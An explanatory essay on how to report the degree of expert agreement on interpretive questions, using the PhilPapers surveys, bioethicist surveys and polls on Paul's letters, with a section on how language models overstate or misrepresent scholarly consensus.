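# Reporting how far experts agree on questions without quantitative evidence

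## What a claim of expert consensus says

A consensus claim is a statement about how many experts hold a view, such as "most historians think X", "scholars agree that X" or "ethicists are divided over X". Textbooks, encyclopaedias and journalists have long used such statements to summarise a field for people who cannot read its literature themselves. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions, now make them too, including in answers about scripture, history and ethics. Such claims can persuade people. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults saw mock social-media posts about 60 real-world claims, and almost all moved their beliefs towards the apparent consensus.

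### Questions that no trial can settle

An interpretive question is one that people answer by weighing texts, arguments or values, because no measurement or experiment can settle it. For example, did Paul write the New Testament letter to the Ephesians, which carries his name? Did the western Roman Empire fall mainly because of outside attack or its own weakness? Is it wrong to raise animals for food? Biblical scholars, historians and moral philosophers have written at length on these questions.

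In a drug trial, researchers decide beforehand what will count as success, such as survival after a year, then give the drug to a randomly chosen half of the patients and count the survivors in both groups. Another hospital can repeat the trial. If most cardiologists believed in the drug but the patients who took it died sooner, the result would be evidence against their view. Nobody can rerun the fifth century without the Goths, and no instrument can measure wrongness. Experts on interpretive questions therefore lack an outside check on the opinion they share, and so does anyone who hears about it from them.

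Measurement still plays a part. A laboratory can date a parchment, and a reader can count the words in Ephesians that appear in none of Paul's other letters, but the count cannot settle whether a new subject, a secretary or a later imitator accounts for them. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, argues that in the humanities new materials and new distinctions can change both the question and the criteria for judging answers to it. In a clinical trial, by contrast, researchers set both before enrolling patients.

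Interpretive questions have evidence, but of a different kind, and it helps to keep it separate from the number of experts who agree. Agreement is the share of a stated group of experts who hold a view. Evidence is the texts, objects, testimony and arguments that bear on a question, whoever believes what. Confidence is a judgement, based on both, of how much support a finding has. Climate science makes the same distinctions. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) instructs writers of the UN climate panel's reports to evaluate evidence and agreement first and to derive any level of confidence from the two. It warns against reading confidence as a probability. For matters "not amenable to measurement", it instructs them to leave confidence out and describe only the evidence and the agreement. Most interpretive questions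 would fall under that instruction.

### Four meanings of "scholars agree"

Someone who writes "scholars agree that X" may mean that most experts believe X, that the evidence for X is strong, that X is probably true, or that dissent from X is not respectable. Often all four are true. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, gives the example of HIV. The vast majority of scientists believe that the virus causes AIDS, universities teach it as fact, doctors treat patients accordingly, and the few scientists who deny it struggle to get a hearing. A reader used to cases like this will naturally hear all four meanings in the phrase, even though some can be true without the others.

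A claim of expert consensus can mean simply that most experts believe something. Bart Ehrman, a New Testament scholar who writes a blog for general readers, reports that most critical scholars think Paul did not write Ephesians. He adds that this does not make them right, since for millennia most scientists thought the sun went round the earth. Agreement may not reflect shared evidence either. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller points to the leaders of the world's orthodox religions, who contradict one another on fundamental doctrine but all reject homosexuality. Miller regards this agreement as accidental, because many separate influences happened to produce the same view, and gives it no weight as a sign of knowledge. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker, whose account of consensus Miller was criticising, has published a rebuttal. Experts in the minority may also be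 well respected. Surveys of philosophers find many majority views whose opponents hold chairs and publish in the leading journals.

A theory can have strong evidence without the support of most experts. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes lists five marks of a good theory: inductive support, successful predictions, resistance to attempts at refutation, convergence between different types of evidence, and explanatory success. She holds that the theory of human-caused climate change has all five. Miller imagines a case in which only a minority of scientists accept that theory and the majority prefer a rival that lacks these marks. By Oreskes's reasoning, the minority's theory would still be more credible.

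Evidence can also look strong when the conclusion is false. In another of Miller's hypothetical cases, scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, and studies of patients, live animals and cells all support that conclusion, but tobacco companies paid for every study. There is a good chance that the conclusion is wrong, even though an expert who had read only the studies would call the evidence robust.

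A statement can be probably true even if no expert has considered it. For example, if a scrap of a Greek letter from Roman Egypt lies unread in a museum drawer, a man probably wrote it, since most people who could write then were men. That inference relies on a fact about the period and uses nothing from the scrap itself. Scholars have no opinion about who wrote the letter, and nobody would lose standing by guessing that a woman did.

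A college might dismiss any teacher who denies that Paul wrote Ephesians. That denial would then not be respectable there, whatever the teachers privately believed and whatever the letter's style suggested. Miller, drawing on work by John Beatty, describes a milder case from 1956. Leading American geneticists drafted a consensus statement on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that made them look united to outsiders, although they disagreed seriously about what doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

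That case also raises a doubt about the word "believe", because experts can accept a view, taking it for granted in their work, without thinking it true. In the eighteenth century some scientists thought caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, was real, while others treated it as a useful device, and both groups used it in their reasoning. A New Testament scholar may likewise adopt the usual date of a gospel to get on with an article about something else. Anyone who later counts that article as support for the date is treating acceptance as belief.

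### The parts of a complete claim

Readers can check a claim of consensus if it states the exact proposition, which experts it covers, what share of them agree, the date and the source. "Most scholars think Paul didn't write Ephesians" is vague about the first three and omits the date and source.

A claim of expert consensus can hide disagreement if the proposition is ambiguous. "Paul didn't write the letter" might mean that a secretary chose the wording, that a colleague composed it with Paul's approval, or that an admirer composed it after his death. Scholars who agree that Paul didn't write it may disagree about which of these happened. The sociologist Steve Fuller argues, in Miller's summary, that people may understand the same survey question differently, and that rephrasing it can raise or lower the apparent agreement.

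The expert population is the group whose views the claim is about. For Ehrman it is "critical scholars", which is narrower than everyone who teaches the New Testament professionally. When a reader asked whether the evangelical author Craig Keener counted as one, Ehrman replied that a good bit of Keener's scholarship was critical and a good bit, in his judgement, was not. A different definition of "critical scholar" could change the share of experts who agree, even if no scholar's views changed.

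The words used for the share of experts who agree are imprecise. "Most" can mean anything from 51% to 99%, and "consensus" has no agreed threshold. Tucker reserves "consensus" for complete agreement within a community of experts. Miller objects that hardly any wide agreement in the history of science has been complete, and requires only that the view be well established and the dissenters marginal. If a writer gives even a rough number, readers don't have to guess which usage the writer follows.

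The date given for a claim of consensus should be that of the count or judgement behind it, since people can keep repeating the claim long after experts have changed their views. Ehrman's post on Ephesians reuses an answer he gave years earlier about the Gospel of John and notes that he would say much the same today, but people who copy such claims seldom include a note like this.

The last element of the claim is its source. Ehrman himself raises the question of whether he has taken a survey. When a reader asks how anyone knows that a consensus exists, he answers that the judgement rests on wide knowledge of the field and of the scholars who teach in major universities, colleges and divinity schools. That is one well-placed person's impression, which may well be accurate but is not a tally. Oreskes did tally papers. She took abstracts from a database search for "global climate change", sorted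 them by position, and found none that took the sceptical one. Her result covers what researchers published under that heading, which is close to what they believe but not the same.

An invented example shows the difference the five parts make. A vague version is "Historians agree that the grain tax caused the revolt." A complete version might be "In a 2024 survey by their professional association, 61 of the 84 historians of the province who replied (73%) judged that the revolt would not have broken out that year without the grain tax." The complete version replaces "caused" with a more specific claim that a historian can affirm or deny, and it shows that 23 respondents did not affirm it.

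If nobody has counted how many experts hold a view, a writer can still report the claim completely by saying so. Ehrman's claim could be reported, with the date of his post, as "Bart Ehrman judges, from long acquaintance with the field and without a survey, that more than half of critical scholars think someone other than Paul wrote Ephesians." This tells the reader that the exact share is unknown.

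### How a language model comes to say it

When a language model writes that "most scholars" hold a view, it usually has no count to support the claim and may be producing the words from patterns in its training text. Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing", an advice page by volunteers who clean up machine-written articles, explains that such a model infers what should come next from a large body of text and tends towards the statistically most likely result. If the documents it learned from often attach "most scholars" to a view, the model will probably do so too. The phrase then reflects how often people wrote it, so a handful of popular authors can outweigh a hundred specialists who published little.

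According to Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing", chatbots often present the views of one or two sources as widely held, and write of "scholars" or "reviewers" while citing a single person. In one example from July 2025, a passage in the article on the BRICS group of states claimed that Indian sources "widely interpreted" a reference to terrorism as aimed at Pakistan, but the footnote cited only one newspaper story.

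The other route is retrieval, in which software searches for pages and the model answers from them. The answer then has sources, but here too the number of pages making a claim is not the number of people who hold it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models conflicting statements about fictional people and things. The models preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from private individuals and social-media users, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse this preference.

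Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether reprints make language models more likely to accept false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three word-for-word reprints under different outlets' names. Another small model, phi4, went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, and it accepted none once the researchers told it that the reprints were a single wire story. Two of these models are small and Google has since replaced the third, so the figures don't show how the best current systems would perform. But copies can be mistaken for independent confirmation outside the news too, since study Bibles, encyclopaedias and lecture notes repeat one another's sentences about Ephesians much as newspapers reprint a wire story.

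Even if none of them are copies, a few pages are a poor sample of a field. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 406 claims from expert-curated biology databases. Given five retrieved abstracts per claim, the model matched the databases' verdict only 52.2% of the time. The databases made those errors visible, but errors in history can be harder to see. Jing describes a report in which every citation is genuine and every page checks out, but whose central causal judgement repeats one secondary author without reworking the opposing evidence. If a model introduces that judgement with "historians think", it presents one historian's view as the profession's.

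### Overstated consensus and false balance

A consensus claim can present experts as more united than they are (overstated consensus) or present a lopsided division as even (false balance). Ravid (2021), in a short entry on the web forum LessWrong, calls these mistakes false consensus and false controversy, and notes that people also make such claims on purpose, to make a position hard to oppose or to create doubt.

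In the earlier example of the invented revolt, 61 of 84 historians blamed the grain tax. The answer "Historians now recognise that the grain tax caused the revolt" would overstate the consensus because it leaves out the other 23. If the rebels had also left a charter, and 95 of 100 specialists thought it a forgery, an answer with false balance would be "Scholars remain divided over the charter. Some regard it as genuine, while others believe it is a forgery." Each sentence in that answer is literally true, so a fact-checker who took them one at a time would approve it.

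Auditors have begun to look for the first of these errors in language models. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an instruction to search for topics, such as historical interpretation, on which a model states contested or split-consensus claims as settled, without hedging. The auditor expects a well-calibrated model to hedge at least 67% of the time on contested topics. Counting hedges is a crude measure, because a reader can't tell from "perhaps" whether the experts split 55 to 45 or 90 to 10.

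*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance to journalists' wish to avoid bias by presenting both sides and letting the audience decide. Its definition covers cases where "a clear consensus or evidence" favours one side, but expert consensus and evidence don't always match. A reporter who gives equal space to a small minority with good arguments may represent the evidence fairly but mislead readers about how many experts hold each view. The reporter can correct this by stating how many do, without cutting the minority's arguments.

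*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that none of the three models it tested drifted towards false balance when users expressed scepticism about science. In the Llama model's answers, a measure of consensus-asserting language rose instead, from 0.066 to 0.185. This firmness does little harm where a consensus exists. But if a model reacted in the same way to a user who doubted the majority view of Ephesians, it would overstate how far experts agree.

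## Surveys of philosophers and ethicists

Two surveys have asked many philosophers where they stand on interpretive questions. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reported the results of the first, the 2009 PhilPapers Survey. A larger PhilPapers Survey followed in 2020. On the questions these surveys covered, a writer can cite a count to support a claim such as "most philosophers think X". However, the same count can yield several percentages, and each supports a different claim.

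### How the 2020 survey worked

In October 2020 the organisers emailed 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey within about a month. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, the organisers invited all 6,112 permanent and tenure-track staff of philosophy departments that had at least four members and offered a bachelor's degree. In other countries they invited only philosophers who had published in English, another 1,573 people.

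Each respondent got 40 main questions and a random ten of the 60 additional ones, and could then answer the other 50. Just over half answered all 100. Most questions offered two or three short labels as answers, for example "God: theism or atheism?" Respondents could accept a label or lean toward it, or they could judge each label separately and endorse several. They could also write in another view, say that the question was too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter, say that they were undecided or not familiar enough with the issue, or skip the question.

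The organisers included no questions from non-Western traditions or from outside analytic philosophy, the style of argument that dominates English-speaking departments. They looked for some but found none that suited multiple choice and that enough of the people on their list would recognise. Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,430 called themselves analytic philosophers and 113 continental (the tradition of Hegel and Heidegger), while 1,004 worked in the US and ten in France. The organisers did not invite professors in Japan who publish only in Japanese. When a report cites this survey, "philosophers" therefore means people with posts in philosophy departments, most of whom work in English and in the analytic style.

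### Results, from lopsided to split

The table gives seven results from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, the website where the organisers published their figures. Each percentage covers people who accepted or leaned toward a view, and leaves out anyone who skipped the question or felt too unfamiliar with it.

| Question | Most popular answer | Next | Answered | Skipped or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
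| First-trimester abortion, no special circumstances | Permissible, 81.7% | Impermissible, 13.1% | 1,122 | 58 |
| External world | Non-skeptical realism, 79.5% | Idealism, 6.6% | 1,764 | 21 |
| God | Atheism, 66.9% | Theism, 18.9% | 1,770 | 15 |
| Meta-ethics | Moral realism, 62.1% | Moral anti-realism, 26.1% | 1,719 | 66 |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible, 48.0% | Only animal products permissible, 26.5% | 1,764 | 21 |
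| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology, 32.1% | 1,741 | 44 |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes, 39.0% | One box, 31.2% | 1,071 | 714 |

Non-skeptical realism is the view that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it. Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Philosophers have argued for decades about which choice is right.

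No answer in the survey drew more support than the permissibility of early abortion, except on a question about which creatures are conscious. If "consensus" means agreement above 90%, there is hardly any in philosophy. On Newcomb's problem, by contrast, 40% of those who completed the survey had no answer, and the rest divided almost evenly between taking one box, taking two boxes and something else.

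A few questions were about what a dead author meant, which makes them similar to questions that historians and biblical scholars study. Asked about David Hume, 54.9% read him as a naturalist and 36.5% as a sceptic. On Immanuel Kant, 45.4% thought he described one world and 34.9% two, but more than a third of those who saw that question skipped it or said they didn't know the issue well enough.

Support in these figures can include both respondents who accept a view and those who only lean toward it. In 2009, 61.9% of respondents accepted atheism and 11.0% leaned toward it. For moral realism, 32.2% accepted it and 24.2% leaned toward it, so more than two in five of its supporters only leaned. The statement "most philosophers accept moral realism" would therefore have been false that year if "accept" was used in the survey's sense.

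The normative ethics figures need another distinction. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, consequentialism judges them by their results, and virtue ethics starts from good character. Many philosophers see merit in more than one. An inclusive count credits a view with everyone who endorsed it, including people who also endorsed a rival, while an exclusive count credits it only with people who endorsed nothing else. PhilPeople gives both:

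| View | Inclusive | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

Deontology comes second on the inclusive count and consequentialism comes second on the exclusive one, because 39% of deontology's supporters also endorsed another view, compared with 30% of consequentialism's. A report could fairly say either that a quarter of respondents are only virtue ethicists or that 37% find virtue ethics at least attractive. Both counts miss some people with mixed views, since 31 respondents wrote in "pluralism" as an alternative answer and so don't appear under any of the three labels. The choice of count hardly matters on questions where few people want to combine answers. Moral realism, for example, has 62.1% on the inclusive count and 61.6% on the exclusive one.

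### One count, four percentages

Even with the counting rule fixed, a percentage depends on its denominator. For example, 1,067 respondents accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and that count has at least four reasonable denominators.

| Denominator | Result | A sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,719 people who answered the question | 62% | "Of the philosophers who answered, 62% accepted or leaned toward moral realism." |
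| 1,516 endorsements of realism or anti-realism, without "other" | 70% | "Among those who took a side, realists outnumbered anti-realists by about seven to three." |
| 1,785 people who completed the survey | 60% | "Of the philosophers who completed the survey, 60% reported support for moral realism." |
| 7,685 people invited | 14% | "At least 14% of the philosophers invited support moral realism." |

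The first is the natural one for most purposes. The second is useful for comparing two camps, but it excludes the undecided and everyone who rejects the choice, so it shouldn't be reported as "70% of philosophers". The third counts 66 people who skipped the question or felt unfamiliar with it as having declined to support realism, which is true but is little evidence of their views.

The 14% figure is easy to misuse. An opponent of moral realism could write "only 14% of philosophers say they are moral realists", even though most of the other 86% never replied. The true share among those invited could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 5,900 who didn't complete the survey supported realism, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the count alone can't rule them out. Narrowing the range requires arguing that the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

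The first three figures for moral realism support the same conclusion, but those for Newcomb's problem do not. The 418 people who would take both boxes were 39% of those who answered, 56% of those who picked one of the two options and 23% of those who completed the survey. "Most philosophers would take both boxes" is true only of the second group, and a reader could not tell that from the sentence.

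### Who did not reply

The organisers looked for two selection effects. People who reply to a survey may differ from those who ignore it, and people who volunteer for extra questions may differ from those who stop at 50.

They could check the second directly. Each additional question went to a random sixth of respondents as part of their compulsory 50, and that group should be representative of respondents as a whole. One question was whether you would choose immortality. Among everyone who saw it, 43.3% said yes and 39.9% said no. In the random group, 36.7% said yes and 44.1% said no, which reverses the result. That group had only about 300 members, so chance may explain part of the difference, but it is still a reason not to quote the headline figures for the additional questions to the last decimal.

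Non-response is harder to examine because non-respondents left no answers. But the organisers knew where everyone on their list worked, and could estimate each person's speciality from publications and gender from first names. The share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was 1.5 times as large among respondents as on the whole list. The ratio was about 0.5 for specialists in particular traditions, such as Asian or continental philosophy, and 0.77 for women.

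Weighting can correct for this imbalance by making answers from under-represented groups count for more. Weighting by gender alone would count each woman's answers about 1.3 times (1 divided by 0.77) and each man's about 0.9 times. The organisers weighted by gender and speciality together. Support for moral realism, as a share of everyone who completed the survey, fell from 59.8% to 57.7%, and support for atheism changed by a similar amount. Few results changed by more than three points. The largest change was a drop of more than nine points in support for the view that true contradictions are impossible.

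Weighting works only if the women who replied think like the women who didn't, and likewise for every other group. The organisers thought further biases were likely. Metaphysicians who find questionnaires about metaphysics silly don't reply, and giving extra weight to the metaphysicians who do won't make the results reflect the missing views.

### Comparing 2009 with 2020

A consensus claim needs a date, since views can change. However, the headline figures from the 2009 and 2020 surveys can't be compared directly, because they used different samples and counting rules. Virtue ethics had 18.2% in 2009, the lowest of the three theories, and 37.0% in 2020, the highest. The 2009 survey covered only 99 leading departments, counted people towards a theory only if they endorsed no other, and kept people who skipped the question in the denominator. When the organisers applied the same rules to similar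 departments in 2020, virtue ethics had 18.2% again.

The overall figures for theism are also misleading, because they show a rise from 14.6% to 18.9%, while support in comparable departments fell to 12.5%. Views changed only modestly on most questions. The largest shift in eleven years was 7.5 points by the organisers' measure, which tracks how a view gained or lost relative to its rivals. A careful figure from 2020 is therefore unlikely to be badly out of date on most of these questions, although this inference rests on one earlier interval.

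### How well philosophers know their colleagues' views

Most claims of consensus come from an expert's memory, not a survey. In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers tested how well philosophers know their colleagues' views with the Metasurvey, which asked them to predict how the target group, 1,972 staff of the 99 departments, would answer each of the 30 questions in the main survey. Of that group, 931 (47%) completed the main survey and 216 made predictions. The predictions greatly underestimated how many colleagues would give an "other" answer, so Bourget and Chalmers removed that category from both the predictions and the results, and rescaled the remaining answers to total 100%.

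The average forecast missed by 14.79 percentage points. On a question with two answers, that is like predicting an even split when the result is about 65 to 35. Philosophers outside the target group did slightly worse, missing by 16.66 points.

Forecasters made some of their largest errors on views that most respondents shared. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Forecasters expected 70.5% to favour switching tracks, and 89.9% did. They expected 67.0% to favour scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories truly describe the world, and 86.6% did. For moral realism, they expected 52.9%, and the result was 67.0%. These results exclude "other" answers, so they are higher than the percentages of all respondents. Of everyone who completed the 2009 survey, 68.2% would switch, 7.6% would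 not, and 24.2% gave another kind of answer.

Written descriptions of such figures need checking too. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, their first short account, Bourget and Chalmers wrote that forecasters had underestimated support for "not switching". This is the reverse of the actual result, which they state correctly further down the same page.

Individual errors can cancel out in a group average. On Newcomb's problem the typical forecaster missed by 15.7 points, but some guessed too high and others too low, and their average of 60.0% for two boxes was almost exactly right (59.6%). On the trolley problem nearly everyone missed in the same direction, so averaging didn't help. Asking a dozen experts for their impressions will improve on asking one only where their errors go in different directions, and nobody can tell from the impressions alone whether they do.

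The average forecast misidentified the more popular view on four of the 30 questions, including whether aesthetic value is objective or subjective. Forecasters expected the subjective view to get 67.7%, but it got 45.7%. On three more questions, they wrongly expected a near tie. For example, they predicted an even split on whether there is a real distinction between statements true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements that depend on how the world is, but 71% of those who took a side thought there was. An expert who said in good faith that the profession was evenly divided on this would have presented a false balance.

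The forecasters slightly underestimated support for views they held themselves, by 2.5 points on average, and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4 points. Younger philosophers tended to forecast better (the correlation between year of birth and accuracy was 0.29), so long experience doesn't seem to have helped.

If biblical scholars know their colleagues' views about as well as philosophers do, a single expert's claim from memory, like Bart Ehrman's about Ephesians, deserves a margin of some 15 points either way. With that margin, a remembered 85% is still a majority, but a remembered 60% might not be. The margin is only a rough guide because it comes from volunteers in one field who had no earlier count to learn from. It also can't easily be updated, since PhilPapers decided against a second Metasurvey in 2020 because the results of the first survey had become well known.

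Mistaken beliefs about colleagues' views can also affect what philosophers publish. Bourget and Chalmers imagine an author who accepts the distinction between the two kinds of statement but leaves it out of an article because she thinks most philosophers reject it. Anyone who estimated the profession's view from its journals would count her as rejecting the distinction, or not count her at all.

### Surveys of bioethicists

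Bioethicists study moral questions in medicine and biology and advise hospitals and governments, so their views matter to people outside the field. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 824 bioethicists in the US. The researchers contacted 1,713 people who had spoken at the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities conference in 2021 or 2022 or belonged to a US training programme in bioethics, and 48% responded, twice the rate of the 2020 philosophers' survey.

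Of the bioethicists surveyed, 87% thought abortion ethically permissible. While 82% would permit selecting embryos to avoid somewhat painful medical conditions, 22% would permit it for traits such as eye colour or height. About 59% thought it permissible for clinicians to help patients end their own lives on request, and 15% would allow payment for organs such as kidneys. Pierson and colleagues also found that bioethicists were more likely than the American public to accept abortion and less likely to accept compensation for organ donors. A second report on the same survey, *Bioethicists’ Perspectives on Ethical Research*, found broad opposition to publishing instructions for making viruses that could cause a pandemic, but found bioethicists divided over whether trials in low-income countries may follow local standards of care.

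A summary by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls bioethicists "more divided" on medical aid in dying. Since 59% are in favour, another writer could as fairly say that most bioethicists accept it. Readers who are given the percentage can see that both phrases describe the same finding.

Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, compare these results with a survey of their own. They wrote to scholars who had published articles in nine bioethics journals in 2021, and to the editors and board members of those journals and ten others. In reply, 200 scholars rated 60 statements on a five-point scale from full agreement to full disagreement. On abortion, 77.5% fully or mostly agreed that it is permissible. The other two surveys found similar majorities, 87% of American bioethicists and 82%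 of philosophers. Because the three surveys had different populations and wordings, their similar results support a claim of consensus more strongly than any one of them could alone.

The two surveys of bioethicists are further apart on assisted dying. In the American sample, 59% accepted assistance from clinicians, while 73.5% of the journal sample accepted voluntary active euthanasia, in which the doctor gives the fatal dose. The higher figure for euthanasia is somewhat surprising, because many people find it harder to accept than assistance. The gap more likely reflects a difference between the samples, since the journal sample probably included many scholars from outside the US, but the answer scale may also have contributed.

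Religion has a large effect on these figures. In the journal sample, 60.5% of theists disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of atheists. If a field contained only these two groups, and they disagreed at the same rates, 20% of the field would disagree if one member in five were a theist and 35% if half were. The overall figure can therefore change without anyone changing their mind. In *At the Table or On the Menu* (Cranston 2024), a physician writing for a Christian medical association takes the American results as confirmation of how far to the left the field lies. The survey can't show whether arguments led bioethicists to these views or people who already held them chose bioethics. This problem is more serious in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists who took a side in 2020 were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers.

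Respondents to the journal survey also split three ways on whether children with gender dysphoria should have access to puberty blockers: 35% agreed, 33.5% disagreed and 31.5% couldn't say or didn't know the issue well enough. Excluding the last group raises agreement to 51%, which a careless writer could report as "most bioethicists".

### Do short labels distort what philosophers think?

An essay in the magazine The Point objects to the survey format itself. It argues that much of the best philosophy challenges the question instead of choosing an answer, and that a list of "-isms" leaves this work out. One example is Cora Diamond's paper "Eating Meat and Eating People". Diamond is clearly troubled by the eating of animals, but her main argument is that the usual case against it misunderstands what is at issue. The answer "vegetarianism" might record her conclusion correctly, but it would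 omit the argument people read the paper for.

That point about what a percentage leaves out is sound, but it weakens the claim "62% of philosophers share a theory of moral facts" much more than "62% chose the label 'moral realism'". The organisers also let people decline to choose, and how many did so varied widely between questions. In 2009, 37.2% gave an answer other than empiricism or rationalism (roughly, whether knowledge comes from the senses or from reason), and 9.8% called that question too unclear to answer. On the question about God, only 12.6% gave some other answer. A large "other" group is a sign that a question suits its respondents badly, and a reporter should mention it. A small one is weaker evidence of a good fit, because the philosophers most hostile to the format could ignore the invitation.

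Bourget and Chalmers deliberately used labels instead of longer definitions. They accepted that many of the labels were ambiguous, but argued that longer definitions would involve more arbitrary decisions and introduce new ambiguities. They also expected people to report the results as "n% of philosophers are Platonists" however the questions were worded, and thought it less misleading to use the same words in the questions. This keeps headlines consistent with the questions, but two people who ticked "physicalism" may have understood the term differently.

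Question order can change answers too. The 2020 organisers also asked about a case in which the only way to save five people is to push a man off a footbridge. Excluding "other" answers, the share of respondents who would divert the trolley was 77.5% or 89.2%, depending on which of the two cases they saw first. That is a big difference for people who think about such cases professionally, but it was unusual. The organisers checked all 9,900 ordered pairs of questions and found only one other effect that stood out. It was between two questions with no obvious connection, and they left open whether it was a random fluctuation.

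Answer options can mislead when none of them means "I don't know". Pierson and colleagues asked at which of several ages it is most important to prevent a death, and 63% answered that all are equally important. Taken literally, that means preventing a child's death is no more important than preventing a very old person's. One of the survey's authors suspects that some people who found it hard to choose between a baby, a ten-year-old and a 25-year-old used "equally important" to mean "unsure". She thinks far more people would have said no to a yes-or-no question on whether preventing a death is equally important at any age. Anyone who cites such a percentage should therefore also list the answer options.

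## Who counts as an expert

Two polls of biblical scholars, taken thirteen years apart, asked which New Testament letters come from Paul. A writer could cite one to show that scholars are evenly split over Ephesians, or the other to show that most of them connect the letter with Paul. The polls offered different answer options and reached different people.

Thirteen letters name Paul as their author. Scholars call seven of them undisputed: Romans, 1 and 2 Corinthians, Galatians, Philippians, 1 Thessalonians and Philemon. The six disputed letters are Ephesians, Colossians, 2 Thessalonians and the three Pastoral letters (1 Timothy, 2 Timothy and Titus).

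### Two polls on Paul's letters

Paul Foster, a New Testament scholar at Edinburgh, took the earlier poll in September 2011 at the British New Testament Conference in Nottingham. *Who Wrote 2 Thessalonians?* (Foster 2012) gives the results. His form asked whether Paul wrote each letter, with the options yes, no and uncertain. About 109 people returned it, which he estimates was 70% of the audience. He calls the survey "not rigorously scientific". The audience had come to a paper arguing that Paul did write 2 Thessalonians, so the figures for that letter need the most caution.

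Bruce Longenecker and his doctoral student Zen Hess ran the later poll in November 2024, at the Society of Biblical Literature's meeting in San Diego. They asked 153 members how far Paul was involved in each letter: significantly, somewhat, not at all, or not sure. B. J. Oropeza, a professor of biblical studies, describes the results in *Which Letters of Paul did Paul Really Write?* on Patheos. *The 2024 Survey of Pauline Scholars* (2024), a post on the blog The Sacred Page, adds a breakdown for Ephesians. In the table, "involved" combines "significantly" and "somewhat".

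| Letter | 2011: by Paul | 2011: not by Paul | 2011: uncertain | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ephesians | 39 (36%) | 42 (39%) | 28 (26%) | 65% involved, 29% not involved, 7% unsure |
| Colossians | 56 (51%) | 17 (16%) | 36 (33%) | Majority for "significantly involved" |
| 2 Thessalonians | 63 (57%) | 13 (12%) | 35 (32%) | Majority for "significantly involved" |
| 2 Timothy | 26 (24%) | 58 (54%) | 24 (22%) | 50% involved, 51% not involved or unsure |
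| 1 Timothy | 23 (21%) | 59 (55%) | 25 (23%) | Majority not involved or unsure |
| Titus | 25 (23%) | 62 (57%) | 21 (19%) | Majority not involved or unsure |

The 2024 figures for Ephesians add up to 101%, which puzzled the blogger at The Sacred Page, but rounding could explain it. For example, if 99 of 153 people had answered "involved", 44 "not involved" and 10 "not sure", the rounded percentages would be 65, 29 and 7. Foster's percentages for Ephesians also add up to 101. Rounding could also account for the extra point for 2 Timothy, which Oropeza jokingly attributes to someone voting twice.

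All 109 of Foster's respondents accepted five of the seven undisputed letters as Paul's, and 108 accepted each of the other two, Philippians and Philemon. None of them thought Paul wrote Hebrews, an anonymous work that older tradition credited to him.

Even so, Foster concludes that the consensus on seven authentic letters, meaning the view that Paul wrote those seven and no others, "simply does not exist". Anyone who held that view would have had to answer "no" on 2 Thessalonians, and only 13 people did. "Scholars accept seven letters" could mean that Paul wrote at least seven, on which Foster's respondents agreed almost completely, or that he wrote only seven, which at most about one in eight of them thought.

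Foster also found that authors who report the consensus often don't share it. James Dunn describes seven letters as virtually unquestioned as Paul's, but he also accepts 2 Thessalonians and thinks Timothy probably wrote Colossians while Paul was alive. Timothy Gombis reports that most scholars regard only seven as certainly Paul's, but he accepts all thirteen. A researcher who counted every textbook that mentions the seven-letter consensus as a vote for it would wrongly include Gombis among its supporters.

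### Why the results for Ephesians differ

Between the two polls, support for a link with Paul rose from 36% to 65%. Opposition fell only from 39% to 29%, while the share who were unsure fell from 26% to 7%. The new wording could explain this, because "somewhat involved" gives an answer to people who think Paul had some role in the letter but hesitate to call him its author. Michael Bird, for example, describes Paul as the "commissioning editor" of Ephesians. Someone with that view could reasonably have given any of the three answers in 2011, but in 2024 would surely have said that Paul was involved.

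According to Oropeza, Ephesians did not get a majority for "significantly involved". If that answer is the closest match to a "yes" in 2011, the gap between the polls shrinks from 29 points to 14 at most. The blogger at The Sacred Page doubts that wording mattered much, since scholars know that "write" has several senses. Paul dictated Romans to Tertius, who greets the readers in his own name, and nobody denies that Romans is Paul's. But scholars may still choose different senses when they fill in a form.

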